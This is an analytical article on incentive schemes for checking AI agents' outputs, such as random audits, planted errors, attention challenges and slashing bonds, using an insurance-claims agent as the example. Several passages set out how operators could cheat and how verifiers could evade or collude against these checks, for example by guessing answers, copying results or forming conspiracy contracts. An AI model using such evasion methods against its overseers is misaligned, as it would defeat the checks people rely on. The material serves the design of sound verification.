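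Outsiders who can challenge without posting a bond beforehand may not make up for the checks that bonded verifiers skip. Mamageishvili and Felten analyse a case with one bonded verifier and one such outsider, who collects a reward only if the bonded verifier has missed the fraud. In the insurance example, checking a claim would earn the outsider an average of 33 cents (0.4% of one-sixth of $500) but cost $2, so the outsider would never check. With several bonded verifiers, an outsider who could collect all their stakes might have enough reason to check.

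### Challenging without checking

A verifier who does not want to spend $2 on a check can also challenge a result without checking it and hope that it is false. Landis included this option in a model with one operator and one verifier. When checking is free, the model has a pure equilibrium in which the operator is honest and the verifier does not challenge. Landis argues that when checking costs money, the two sides randomise instead.

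In the numerical example, each side posts a bond of s, a check costs s/24, and undetected fraud yields 24s. A successful challenger receives s/2, and a failed challenger loses s. In Landis's solution, the operator is honest with probability 67/96, or about 70%. The verifier checks four-fifths of the time and challenges without checking in four-fifths of the remaining cases.

This is not an equilibrium. At that level of honesty, the verifier's three options have these average payoffs:

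- checking: (29/96)(s/2) − s/24 = 0.109s
- neither checking nor challenging: 0
- challenging blindly: (29/96)(s/2) − (67/96)s = −0.547s

A player randomises only between equally good options. At these odds the verifier does better by checking, so it would check every time. The operator would then stop cheating, because it would certainly be caught. The general proof in Landis's appendix has the same flaw, because it sets the verifier's average payoff across all three options to zero instead of equalising the payoffs of the options the verifier uses.

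In the standard solution, the verifier is indifferent between checking and doing nothing when the operator cheats one time in twelve, because the expected gain from a check, (1/12)(s/2), equals its cost, s/24. Blind challenges would lose 0.875s on average at that rate, so the verifier makes none. The operator is indifferent between cheating and being honest when the verifier checks 24 times in 25. Liu and Zeng's general solution, which also allows blind challenges, gives the same two rates. Landis's main conclusion, that full honesty on both sides is not an equilibrium once checking has a cost, still holds after the correction.

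Blind challenges become a danger when the penalty for a failed challenge is small. Landis observes that a verifier with a very small stake would rather risk it than pay for a check. Liu and Zeng's solution implies that, in the insurance example, this happens when the penalty is below about $2. The verifier would then never check and would instead challenge about 83% of claims at random, so honest operators would face constant disputes.

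Challenging a result without checking it works only if somebody else finds the evidence. Liu and Zeng regard these blind challenges as impractical on rollups, where the challenger has to prove the error and must do the computation to win. They think blind challenges are feasible where an authority investigates each accusation, such as when a player reports a cheat in a game. A dispute over whether an agent interpreted an insurance policy properly could easily work the same way, with a panel reading the file after anyone complains.

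### Other reasons to check

These models include only the payments that the system itself makes or takes away. Landis acknowledges that people do run verifiers on real rollups, and suggests that frequent users may want to be sure their own transactions are safe, and that traders and application developers need the data that running a verifier provides. For them, checking is partly a by-product of something they would do anyway.

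A verifier's own exposure to fraud has the same effect as a larger L. If a verifier stood to lose $5,000 from a false settlement, as the insurer does, the operator's cheating rate would be 2/5,500, or about 1 claim in 2,750. That is one-eleventh of the rate with a verifier who has no exposure. The advantage shrinks if several exposed parties each leave the work to the others. In July 2015, Bitcoin miners skipped the checks even though their own income was at risk.

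Mamageishvili and Felten expect real systems to be safer than their equilibrium suggests, because some verifiers care about their reputation and some are altruistic. Reputation gives verifiers a reason to check only if customers can eventually find out who didn't. Suppose 5% of missed frauds come to light, and each one that does loses the verifier $10,000 of future business. The average loss is $500 per missed fraud, enough to halve the cheating rate in the insurance example. If none come to light, a careless verifier's reputation stays as good as a careful one's. *Looking for Attention* likewise argues that robust penalties for detected fraud do not by themselves resolve the dilemma.

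Reynouard, Gorelkina and Laraki (2024), in *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design*, tested the appeal to altruism in a model with three types of verifier. Altruistic verifiers always follow the rules, selfish ones do whatever pays them most, and faulty ones may do anything. They found that honest checking is almost never an equilibrium for the selfish verifiers, and that where it is, small changes in the numbers of selfish and faulty participants undo it. Free-riding remains an equilibrium under such changes unless the designer adds fines and deliberate errors. The model describes a blockchain where a block becomes final once enough verifiers endorse it, so the results do not carry over directly to a challenge game, where a single objection is enough.

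They also considered whether selfish verifiers could police one another, for example by halting the blockchain for several blocks whenever they caught one free-riding. Everyone would lose rewards during the halt, so free-riding would become expensive. But a faulty verifier could trigger the punishment at will by acting like a free-rider, so they concluded that the arrangement would not last.

In a challenge game, one altruist who checked everything would be enough to keep operators honest if they knew about it. A part-time altruist would help less. Suppose that a volunteer checks a random half of the insurance claims and splits the reward whenever the paid verifier catches the same fraud. The paid verifier would respond by checking 67% of claims instead of 83%, which leaves the total chance of detection at 83%. Because the paid verifier would have to share some rewards, the operator would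 cheat on 0.53% of claims instead of 0.4%. The operator would do better by being honest only if the volunteer checked more than five claims in six, and the paid verifier would then have no reason to check any.

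## Which payments make checking worthwhile again?

The verifier's dilemma persists because verifiers earn nothing from a check that finds no fault. To address this, a customer can audit a fixed share of results, regardless of what the audits find. The system can also plant faults for verifiers to find, or fine verifiers who can't show that they checked. These remedies are easiest to analyse when two honest runs of an agent give identical output, so we assume for now that they do.

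### Random audits

Suppose the insurer reruns a random share p of all claims and keeps doing so even after a year of clean results. An operator who submits a false settlement then loses its bond B with probability p and gains U with probability 1 − p. Cheating does not pay if

B > (1 − p)U/p.

With a $5,000 prize and a 10% audit rate, the bond must exceed $45,000, which is 45 times the bond in the example. Landis solves the same inequality for the audit rate, p > U/(U + B), and notes that the rate must be close to 100% if the prize is much larger than the bond.

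| Audit rate | Bond needed | Cost of audits per claim | Interest on the bond per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $495,000 | $0.02 | $476 |
| 10% | $45,000 | $0.20 | $43.27 |
| 50% | $5,000 | $1.00 | $4.81 |
| 83.3% | $1,000 | $1.67 | $0.96 |

The last column assumes that each claim ties up its own bond for a week, at 5% annual interest. Every row then costs more than the $2 per claim that checking every claim would cost. If each claim tied up its bond for only a day, auditing half the claims would cost about $1.69 per claim, a small saving.

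An operator could spread the interest over many claims by backing them all with one bond, but it could then cheat on many of them at once. At a 10% audit rate, ten false settlements against a single $45,000 bond would earn it about $15,700 on average, because it can lose the bond only once.

The insurer can also face the verifier's dilemma, because thousands of clean results give it a reason to cut the audit budget. Landis avoids this by having a contract on the blockchain do the checking, since a program needs no reward and keeps checking however many results come back clean. But a contract can't run a language model, and Landis acknowledges that other participants would need incentives to do the audits instead.

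### Planted errors

Mamageishvili and Felten point out that a verifier would check every result if false ones appeared often enough, and that the system's designer could plant them. In the insurance example, more than 1 claim in 250 would have to be false. If the designer plants false settlements slightly more often than that and pays $500 for each one caught, a verifier earns a little over $2 per check on average, even without any real fraud. An operator then expects every claim to be checked and has no reason to cheat.

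The $500 would normally come from a dishonest operator's bond, but nobody forfeits a bond over a planted error, so customers have to pay it, at about $2 per claim. That is less than the $3.33 per claim they lose to fraud in the mixed equilibrium, but it saves them nothing compared with checking every claim themselves.

Landis raises two practical objections to having operators make deliberate mistakes. First, somebody has to cover the penalties for them. Second, probably only some operators, such as those belonging to the foundation behind a blockchain, would agree to make them, so verifiers might check only those operators' results.

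Truebit's design answers both objections by letting chance pick the jobs and sparing the operator's bond. Teutsch and Reitwießner set the rate at about one forced error per thousand jobs and make each error unpredictable as follows:

1. The operator chooses a secret random number and posts its hash.
2. The operator runs the job and posts the hashes of two results, one correct and one deliberately wrong.
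3. Ethereum produces its next block. The hash of that block, combined with the secret number, determines whether an error is due. Only the operator can tell at this point.
4. The operator puts forward the wrong result if an error is due, and the correct one otherwise.
5. Verifiers rerun the job and submit sealed decisions on whether to challenge.
6. After the challenge window closes, the operator reveals the secret number. If an error was due, the challengers share a jackpot and the customer receives the correct result.

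Verifiers see only a hash, so a planted wrong result doesn't have to look plausible. But the insurer can't pay a claim until the window closes, because the displayed decision might be the planted one. Planting a fraud would also be much harder if verifiers judged the claim file itself, because somebody would have to forge an invoice and photographs that an experienced verifier couldn't tell from a real fraudster's.

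The jackpot has to cover the cost of all the checks that find nothing. If one job in a thousand has an error and each check costs $2, a lone verifier needs a jackpot of at least $2,000 to break even. But Truebit also gives the operator a share, since the operator could otherwise challenge its own forced error from a second account. Truebit then halves the total jackpot for each additional challenger, to stop people from entering the same challenge under several names. If the operator and one verifier share a $2,000 jackpot, the total shrinks to $1,000 and the verifier gets $500, a quarter of what its thousand checks cost. With ten challengers, each would get 39 cents.

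This is one reason Truebit is expensive. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimated that customers would pay a tax of 500% to 5,000% of the cost of the job. If running the insurance agent costs about as much as rerunning it, the tax would be $10 to $100 on a job that pays $10.

The halving rule also lets an attacker drive verifiers out. The attacker checks jobs until it finds a forced error, then challenges it a hundred times, which wipes out the jackpot for everyone. Once enough verifiers have given up, the attacker posts a false result of its own. Teutsch and Reitwießner reply that verifiers should pick jobs at random and stay as long as the average tax income supports them. If there are six verifiers per job and the attacker controls one-sixth of them, a false result would escape all the others less than 1% of the time. That calculation assumes that the honest verifiers keep working while the attacker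 destroys their income.

An operator could also discourage verifiers from checking by publishing its secret number early to show that no error is due. Truebit's later rules pay half of the operator's bond to anyone who reports such a leak and assign the job to a new operator.

In *A Predictable Incentive Mechanism for TrueBit*, Koch and Reitwießner (2018) thought the main drawback was that verifiers could hardly predict whether taking part would be profitable. People generally prefer a steady income to a rare jackpot of the same average value, so verifiers would be tempted to pool their winnings. Pool members who trust one another may stop checking one another's results.

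Verifiers can also be paid to find planted items that are not errors. Landis suggests hiding "Easter eggs" that a proper search would uncover and a blind challenge would not. Searching pays if the average value of the eggs is at least the cost of a check, even when every operator is honest. Landis does not explain how to hide them, but *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* includes a method for model training. The trainer runs randomly selected stages with alternative random seeds from a list fixed by the protocol, and verifiers earn a reward for each one they identify. These stages are as valid as the others, so planting them does not spoil the model. If they make up 20% of the total, the recommended reward is more than eleven times the cost of rerunning one stage, or about twice what a verifier needs to break even.

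### Attention challenges

An attention challenge requires a verifier to respond in a way that depends on the result of the check, and penalises it for failing to do so. It needs no planted faults. In the version by Mamageishvili and Felten, the verifier has a secret key k and publishes gᵏ, where g is a public element of a mathematical group in which it is infeasible to work out k from gᵏ. For each job, the operator chooses a secret random number r and publishes gʳ along with the input x, whose correct output is f(x). Only the operator and the verifier can then compute gʳᵏ, the operator by raising gᵏ to the power r and the verifier by raising gʳ to the power k.

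The verifier must post a short message if, and only if,

H(gʳᵏ, f(x)) < T,

where H is a hash function and T is a threshold that determines how often a message is due. Without f(x), the verifier can't tell whether this job requires one. The operator later reveals f(x), and can prove that a verifier responded incorrectly by revealing r as well. If f(x) survives the challenge window, the verifier loses its stake. Half goes to the operator and the system burns the rest.

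The incentive depends on five quantities:

- P is the probability that a message is due.
- C is the cost of the check.
- c is the cost of posting a message.
- p is the payment for a message that was due.
- L is the stake a verifier loses by failing to post one.

A verifier who checks earns P(p − c) − C on average, and one who neither checks nor posts loses PL. Checking is the better choice when

P > C/(p − c + L).

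The operator's cheating rate does not appear in this condition, so a verifier has a reason to check even if every operator is honest. Suppose a message is due on 5% of insurance claims and costs $1 to post. The payment and the stake must then total more than $41. A fine of that size alone would make checking better than idling, but a diligent verifier would still lose about $2 per claim and would do better to quit. Mamageishvili and Felten therefore also require the payments to cover the cost of checking and the return the stake could have earned elsewhere. A payment of $41 per message would cover the checking and cost the system an average of $2.05 per claim for each verifier.

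They then calculate that the best stake is zero, with rare but large payments providing all the incentive to check. This calculation overlooks a verifier who posts a message on every claim without checking any. Such a verifier would collect $41 on 5% of claims, an average of $2.05 per claim, and spend $1 on each post, leaving a profit of $1.05 per claim. Their protocol punishes incorrect messages, but a verifier with no stake has nothing to forfeit. In this example, a fine of about $1.11 for each unnecessary message would make checking the better choice again.

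Conway and colleagues use a simpler version in opML. The operator first posts a hash of its own address and the result. Each verifier then hashes its own address with the result and must respond if the hash is below a threshold. They require that the probability of having to respond, multiplied by the penalty for failing to, exceed the cost of the check. In their example, the check costs $0.001, the response probability is 0.1% and the penalty is $1.

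Those numbers do not meet the condition, because the probability times the penalty is $0.001, which equals the cost of the check instead of exceeding it. The condition also omits the cost of responding, which is $1 in the same example, so a verifier loses $1 whether it responds or stays silent. The penalty would have to exceed $2 to make checking worthwhile. The rule also does not include any payment for checking, so verifiers who face only honest operators would lose money on every job.

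Both designs rely on the operator to report lazy verifiers. The operator receives $20.50 of a $41 fine, which gives an honest operator some reason to report them. But an operator planning a $5,000 fraud benefits from lazy verifiers, and might forgo the $20.50 for a while so that they get used to skipping checks.

An attention challenge also works only if the result is hard to guess, but an insurance decision may be just "approve" or "reject". In opML, a verifier could hash each word with the operator's public address and learn the operator's answer by seeing which hash matches the posted one. This would take almost no computation, and the verifier wouldn't have to open the claim file. Mamageishvili and Felten also describe a compact variant that publishes H(x, gʳ, f(x)), but a verifier can guess the answer the same way there because x and gʳ are public.

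Their main version does not publish such a hash, but a verifier can still work out what each answer would require it to do. If a message is due 5% of the time, "approve" and "reject" call for different actions on only 9.5% of claims. The verifier could skip the check on the other 90.5% without risking a fine.

On a rollup, the result is a long hash that summarises all the account balances, so a verifier has almost no chance of guessing it. An insurance agent could have similar protection if f(x) were a hash of every step of its run, not just its decision.

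### When verifiers share the answer

A long hash does not prevent copying. One of ten verifiers could run the check and share the result with the other nine. Each would combine the result with its own key and respond correctly, so the system would pay for ten checks and get one. If the verifier that ran the check made a mistake or took a bribe, all ten would approve the same false result.

An attention challenge tests only whether verifiers know the result that finally stands, so they can pass without computing it. The operator could even send them the answer. If it sends everyone a false result and nobody disputes it, that result stands and they all pass.

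Koch and Reitwießner try to make copying risky. They drop forced errors and have at least two randomly chosen operators do each job independently for equal pay. As the job runs, each operator saves snapshots of the machine's state and mixes a private secret into the hash of each one. It then posts a single hash that commits it to all the snapshots, along with one snapshot selected by that hash. To produce this proof without doing the job, a lazy operator must either get all the snapshots from another operator, which Koch and Reitwießner assume would take more resources than recomputing them, or give that operator its secret. Anyone who learns the secret in time can report it and collect half of the lazy operator's deposit.

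An attacker who controls one-sixth of all accounts would fill both places on a two-operator job less than 2.8% of the time, and all three places on a three-operator job less than 0.5% of the time. But Koch and Reitwießner only conjecture that there is no easier way to fake the proof. They also concede that their scheme does not stop a pool whose members trust a single administrator, who could give them all a false result.

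*Proof of Diligence* (Sheng, Rana and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar personal proof as a lottery ticket. Each verifier reruns a batch of rollup transactions and computes a hash of the full execution trace, which nobody has published. It feeds this hash and its secret key into a function that returns a random-looking number between 0 and 1, plus a proof that the number is right. If the number is below a threshold, the verifier wins a bounty. Other verifiers who have done the work can check the ticket against their own trace, and a verifier caught with a false ticket loses its stake.

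The bounty must exceed the cost of the check divided by the chance of winning. In an example with ten equal verifiers, each wins about one time in five, so the bounty has to be more than five times the cost. For the insurance claim, that would be over $10 per winner. With about two winners per claim, the total would be at least $20, twice the operator's fee. Getting all ten verifiers to check carefully means paying for ten checks, however the system divides the money.

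Sheng and colleagues also analyse copying for a fee, where one verifier offers to do the work and sell the trace hash to the others for less than the cost of a check. There is no stable outcome in which everyone follows a fixed strategy. If all the other verifiers buy, the seller can save the cost of the check by making up a hash, because nobody will notice. If some don't buy, they will expose a false hash, so the seller does better by doing the work.

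A conspiracy of all the verifiers is more dangerous. They can agree on an invented hash and each put a deposit into a contract that confiscates it from anyone who submits something else. They then all collect bounties without checking anything, and earn more than they would by checking. In the ten-verifier example, with a check costing $0.006 and a dispute costing $600, a deposit of about $111 each would be enough to deter them from breaking the agreement.

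The rollup would break up such a group by offering a reward to the first member who secretly reports the true hash. The informer must keep submitting the invented hash to avoid suspicion, which risks losing its stake along with the others. The reward has to cover both that loss and the cost of the dispute, about $723 in the same example. The method works only if the informer stays anonymous, because the conspirators could otherwise write a penalty for informing into their contract.

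In a trial on Ethereum's Goerli test network, ten operators on three continents watched two rollups. The extra software used very little computing power, and claiming a bounty took about as much computation on Ethereum as swapping one token for another. To reduce the work, the software built the trace for only one block in each reporting period, so a valid ticket did not prove that the verifier had rerun the other blocks. Sheng and colleagues left the alert-management software for later. The trial therefore measured how much computation the scheme needed, but did not test whether it would keep verifiers honest when real money was at stake.

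### Who should pay the verifier?

These proofs show that somebody ran a program, but they don't help when the check means inspecting the world, such as reading the second page of a plumber's invoice. Some of the best evidence on such checks comes from human auditors, and it suggests that who pays them matters a great deal. When companies hire their own auditors, they create the same bias toward approval as the fee rule in ERC-8183's reference code, because an auditor who finds too many faults may lose the client.

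*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a remedy tested with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for inaccurate reports. Even so, plants often paid less for an audit than the measurements would have cost, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

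The experiment lasted two years and covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned half the plants in each region to a new system with four changes:

- The plant had to use a randomly assigned auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- An independent technical agency repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the percentage but not which plants the agency would visit.
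- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how accurate their reports were, as measured by these back-checks.

The other plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. Toward the end of the second year, the agency also repeated readings at a random sample of these plants for comparison. It found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance with the pollution limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than suspiciously low readings.

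Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely, a drop of 23 percentage points. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and comparing their reports under each gave a similar result, so the improvement didn't come only from more honest people getting the new jobs. About six months after the last audit, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. The regulator changed its rules in 2015 to require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research centre with which the four economists are affiliated.

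This experiment is stronger evidence than an equilibrium calculation because real auditors faced real temptations and the plants changed what they did. But the auditors received all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues found signs that the accuracy pay had its own effect in the second year, though not from a randomised comparison. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries. The system also depended on an agency doing the back-checks honestly.

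An insurer could copy much of this by assigning verifiers at random, paying them from a levy on all operators, and repeating a fifth of their checks for 40 cents per claim. Random assignment would stop an operator from choosing a lenient verifier, but not from bribing the one it was assigned.

The back-checks would not transfer as easily, because a pollution reading is a number and an insurance verdict may be a single word. An auditor who invents a reading will often be noticeably wrong, even at a clean plant. But if one settlement in 250 is false, a verifier who approves every claim unread will agree with a careful back-check 249 times out of 250. The insurer would learn more by asking the verifier for details that only a reader of the file would know, such as the dates, the amounts and the plumber's description of the damage. If invented details never matched, and 20% of claims were back-checked,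 a fine of just over $10 per mismatch would outweigh the $2 a verifier saves by not reading a claim.

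## What goes wrong when an honest rerun gives a different answer?

Audits and attention challenges compare a verifier's answer with the operator's and treat a difference as somebody's fault. When an AI agent does the work, the answers can differ even though both sides did what they promised.

### Where the differences come from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each position it scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and normally uses them to pick a token at random. Once two runs pick different tokens, their outputs soon diverge. The operator can prevent this by sharing the seed of its random number generator, or by setting the model's "temperature" to zero so that the model always picks the top-scoring token (greedy decoding). But Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*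 (2026) that customers can't set the temperature of reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

Greedy decoding isn't fully repeatable either, because floating-point rounding makes the scores depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. If the chip adds the two small numbers first, their sum is just large enough to round the total up to about 1.008, the next number after 1 that the format can hold. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first and then 0.0027, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is 1.

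The order of additions can change between two runs on the same machine because the server's workload changes. A server groups requests that arrive together into a batch, and its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) divide up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The scores for one insurance claim therefore depend on how many other customers sent requests at the same moment. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* rejects a common explanation, the race between a chip's many processors, because it found that the same multiplication, repeated 1,000 times, gives the same result every time. When Thinking Machines asked a large model 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman, with greedy decoding, it got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace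 as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

Some models are also divided into specialised parts called experts, and each token goes to only a few of them. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the choice of expert can depend on what else is in the batch.

Differences between chips have a larger effect. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran three small language models on three types of Nvidia chip with greedy decoding. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least one pair of chips for 31% to 100% of questions. Between runs on the same type of chip, up to 25% of pairs differed. Changing only the number format can also change the output. Du and Khan (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, switched between two 16-bit formats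 on identical hardware, and 49% to 100% of prompts gave different outputs.

*Tractable Asymmetric Verification for Large Language Models via Deterministic Replicability* (Chong, Ohsaki and Ng, 2025) reports that honest output from one model of graphics chip failed verification on another. EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* describes a service that slashes operators when a verifier's output doesn't match theirs byte for byte. In the company's tests, outputs always matched on the same chip architecture and never matched across different ones, so the service requires operators and verifiers to use identical chips.

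When an honest rerun produces different text, the decision in it sometimes changes too. Yuan and colleagues tested a reasoning model on competition mathematics problems under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across these combinations.

An agent's rerun can also differ because of changes outside the model. An agent that looks up the price of oak flooring for the burst-pipe claim may find a different price an hour later. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) notes that varying replies from tools can make an agent act differently even when its decoding is deterministic. A change of date alone can cause divergence. One of the models that Cooper and colleagues tested inserts the current date into its instructions, and comparisons that ran past midnight showed up to 37.6%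 divergence where there would otherwise have been none. A verifier who reruns a claim during a seven-day challenge window will usually do so on a later date.

Interactions with other agents are even harder to repeat. If the claims agent negotiated the invoice with a repair firm's agent, a rerun would start a new negotiation, and the repair firm's agent might still have the first one in its memory.

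The operator could log every outside reply for the verifier to replay, but the log would contain replies only to requests made in the original run. If the original run searched for "oak flooring price" and the rerun searches for "cost of oak floor", the log has no matching reply. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times each, at a temperature of 1, the usual default, with simulated tools that always returned the same reply to the same request. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, but they often filled in the requests differently, and their final texts matched less than 5% of the time. In 60% of the cases where two runs diverged, they did so within the first two steps.

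Newer models still have this problem. Rabanser and colleagues ran agents built on models released up to mid-2026 five times per task, at zero temperature where possible. Agents that could solve a task often succeeded on some runs and failed on others, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones.

### How small differences add up

A model continues from whatever it has already written, so the first different token changes the context for all the later ones. If each token has an independent chance p of differing, two runs of L tokens agree throughout with probability

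(1 − p)ᴸ.

If two honest runs have a 1 in 10,000 chance of diverging at each token, they still agree 90% of the time after 1,000 tokens, 37% after 10,000 and less than 1% after 50,000. An agent that reads a claim file, reasons about it and calls several tools can easily write 10,000 tokens.

Real tokens don't all carry the same risk because, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a rounding difference changes the choice only when the top two scores are close. The formula is still a fair guide. When Cooper and colleagues estimated p from such near-ties, the predicted divergence was typically about 1.5 times what they measured.

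A high rate of agreement per token doesn't guarantee that the whole answer will match. Karvonen and colleagues found that over 98% of tokens matched when an honest provider and a verifier shared a random seed. At 98%, a 100-token answer would match in full only 13% of the time.

Comparing only the final decisions removes many of these mismatches, because different texts often lead to the same decision. This helps least with borderline claims. An agent that approves a particular claim four times out of five reaches the same decision on a rerun only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²).

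### Two honest runs in a challenge game

The bisection game works only if each step has exactly one correct output. But with floating-point arithmetic, two traces can differ at a step and both be correct.

Suppose the disputed step is the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The operator's chip added the two small numbers first and got 1.008, while the verifier's chip added them to 1 one at a time and got 1. The model's definition doesn't specify an order, so neither side has cheated. The contract then repeats the step in whatever order its code uses. If it gets 1.008, the honest verifier loses the challenge and any bond it posted. If it gets 1, the honest operator loses $1,000. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) observes that most existing verification methods assume exact reproducibility, and proposes accepting small numerical differences instead.

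Because the game lets a single honest challenger defeat a false result, a single honest verifier whose rerun gives a different answer can also defeat a true one. If each of ten verifiers has an independent 5% chance of getting a different answer, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will disagree with an honest operator.

### Most mismatches are innocent

Suppose that verifiers compare only decisions, that 5% of honest reruns reach a different one, and that a rerun exposes every fraud. If operators cheat on 0.4% of claims, as in the mixed equilibrium with one verifier, 1,000 claims would give these results:

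| | Claims | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| False results | 4 | 4 |
| Honest results | 996 | about 50 |

Only about 7% of the mismatches are fraud, even though the check is rarely wrong, because honest claims outnumber false ones 249 to 1. Honest operators get a mismatch on 5% of jobs, so if the system slashed their $1,000 bond every time, they would lose an average of $50 on a job that pays $10.

The cheating rate would fall below 0.4% under such a rule, because verifiers would also be paid for false alarms. At $500 per mismatch, a $2 check on an honest claim earns $25 on average, so verifiers would check every claim even if nobody cheated. This would end the verifier's dilemma, but only because honest operators would be paying for the checks. Fraud would stop being profitable, so all the slashed operators would be innocent, and honest operators would soon leave.

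A verifier could also look for mismatches deliberately. If each rerun has an independent 5% chance of differing, the verifier would need 20 reruns on average, costing $40 in total, to find a mismatch worth $500. If results never match across chip types, a verifier that can choose its hardware would need only one rerun.

When a claim has two possible decisions, requiring a majority of several reruns can at most halve the rate of false alarms against honest operators. Suppose an honest run reaches the less common decision with probability m. A single rerun then disagrees with the operator with probability 2m(1 − m). With many reruns, the majority settles on the more common decision, which still contradicts an honest operator whose own run reached the other one. This happens with probability m, at least half the single-rerun rate. If all claims were alike, a 5% false-alarm rate would fall to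 2.6% at best, however many reruns the customer paid for.

### Why a larger bond does not help

The rule for random audits is that the bond must exceed (1 − p)U/p, where p is the audit rate and U is the operator's gain from an undetected false result. This rule assumes that audits make no mistakes. Allowing for mistakes requires two more rates. The detection rate d is the share of audited false results that the audit flags as false, and the false-alarm rate f is the share of audited honest results that it flags as false. The calculation assumes that the operator cares only about its average income, receives the same $10 fee whether or not it cheats, and cannot predict or appeal a false alarm. An operator caught cheating loses S, the amount slashed, and gains nothing from the fraud.

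Cheating then brings in (1 − pd)U − pdS on average. To make it unprofitable, the designer needs

pdS > (1 − pd)U.

An honest operator loses pfS on average. Because deterrence requires a minimum S, it also imposes a minimum on this loss:

pfS > (f/d)(1 − pd)U.

With a $5,000 prize, a 10% audit rate, 90% detection and 5% false alarms, an honest operator loses an average of $253 per job to false alarms under the smallest bond that makes cheating unprofitable. A larger bond increases this loss in proportion, and a smaller one leaves cheating profitable.

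The actual minimum loss is a little higher, because false alarms make honesty less attractive relative to cheating. Honesty is the better choice only if p(d − f)S > (1 − pd)U, which raises the minimum to f(1 − pd)U/(d − f), or $268. The table uses this stricter condition.

| Audit rate | Slash needed, with 5% false alarms | Honest operator's loss per claim, with 5% false alarms | Honest operator's loss per claim, with 1% false alarms |
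|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $582,900 | $291 | $56 |
| 10% | $53,500 | $268 | $51 |
| 50% | $6,500 | $162 | $31 |
| 100% | $590 | $29 | $6 |

More frequent audits help because they allow a smaller slash. But with 5% false alarms, an honest operator would lose $29 on a $10 job even if the customer audited every claim. At a 10% audit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 5,000 to cut the loss to $1. The customer could instead raise the fee to cover the loss, but $268 would pay for 134 checks of the same claim.

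The loss is proportional to what the operator can gain by cheating, so it is much smaller when the operator can gain only by running a cheaper model. If that saved the whole $10 fee, the minimum loss at a 10% audit rate would be 54 cents per job instead of $268. A system with some false alarms might therefore, at a tolerable cost, deter operators from swapping models but not from making false settlements worth $5,000.

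### The same problem in courts

Courts also punish some innocent people and acquit some guilty ones. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) covers such mistakes in its survey of the economics of law enforcement. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) reports that, in the standard theory, both errors weaken deterrence equally. The term d − f in the condition above shows why. The threat of slashing depends on how much more often the system punishes cheats than honest operators, so one more percentage point of false alarms reduces that threat as much as one less point of detection. In the insurance example, a missed fraud is slightly worse because the operator also keeps the $5,000.

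Rizzolli and Stanca tested the theory in experiments where people could steal from one another, varying the probability of each of the two errors. Both errors significantly affected deterrence, but punishing the innocent had the stronger effect. If operators respond the same way, the formula understates the damage from false alarms.

Operators can also leave, which people subject to the law usually cannot do. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models this for a firm that audits applicants. More auditing keeps out cheats at first, then only flags more honest applicants, and finally drives qualified applicants away. The paper also concludes that a harsher penalty cannot replace better detection without drawbacks when the firm cannot compensate those it wrongly accuses.

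Operators who stay may become too cautious. An entry on legal error at FindLaw explains that people tend to take excessive care when a court might demand it. An insurance operator, for example, might refuse to handle unusual claims because reruns are most likely to disagree on them, leaving those customers without service.

### When attention challenges punish the diligent

An attention challenge harms an honest verifier whose rerun gives a different result from the operator's. In Mamageishvili and Felten's version, the verifier may then post a message when it should stay silent, or stay silent when it should post one.

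Suppose the verifier must post a message on a random share P of claims, an honest rerun differs from the operator's result with probability q, and the hash of a different result is unrelated to the hash of the operator's. Suppose also that the verifier pays a fine L each time it misses a required message or posts an unnecessary one. We leave out payments to the verifier and the cost of posting.

After a differing rerun, the verifier misses a required message with probability P(1 − P) and posts an unnecessary one with the same probability. A verifier who checks every claim therefore pays 2qP(1 − P)L in fines on average. One who never checks and never posts pays PL. Checking is worthwhile only if the difference exceeds the cost of a check, C:

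PL(1 − 2q(1 − P)) > C.

If messages are due on 5% of claims and a check costs $2, the required fine rises quickly with q:

| Honest reruns that differ | Fine needed to make checking worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 0% | $40 |
| 5% | $44 |
| 30% | $93 |
| 50% | $800 |
| 53% or more | no fine is large enough |

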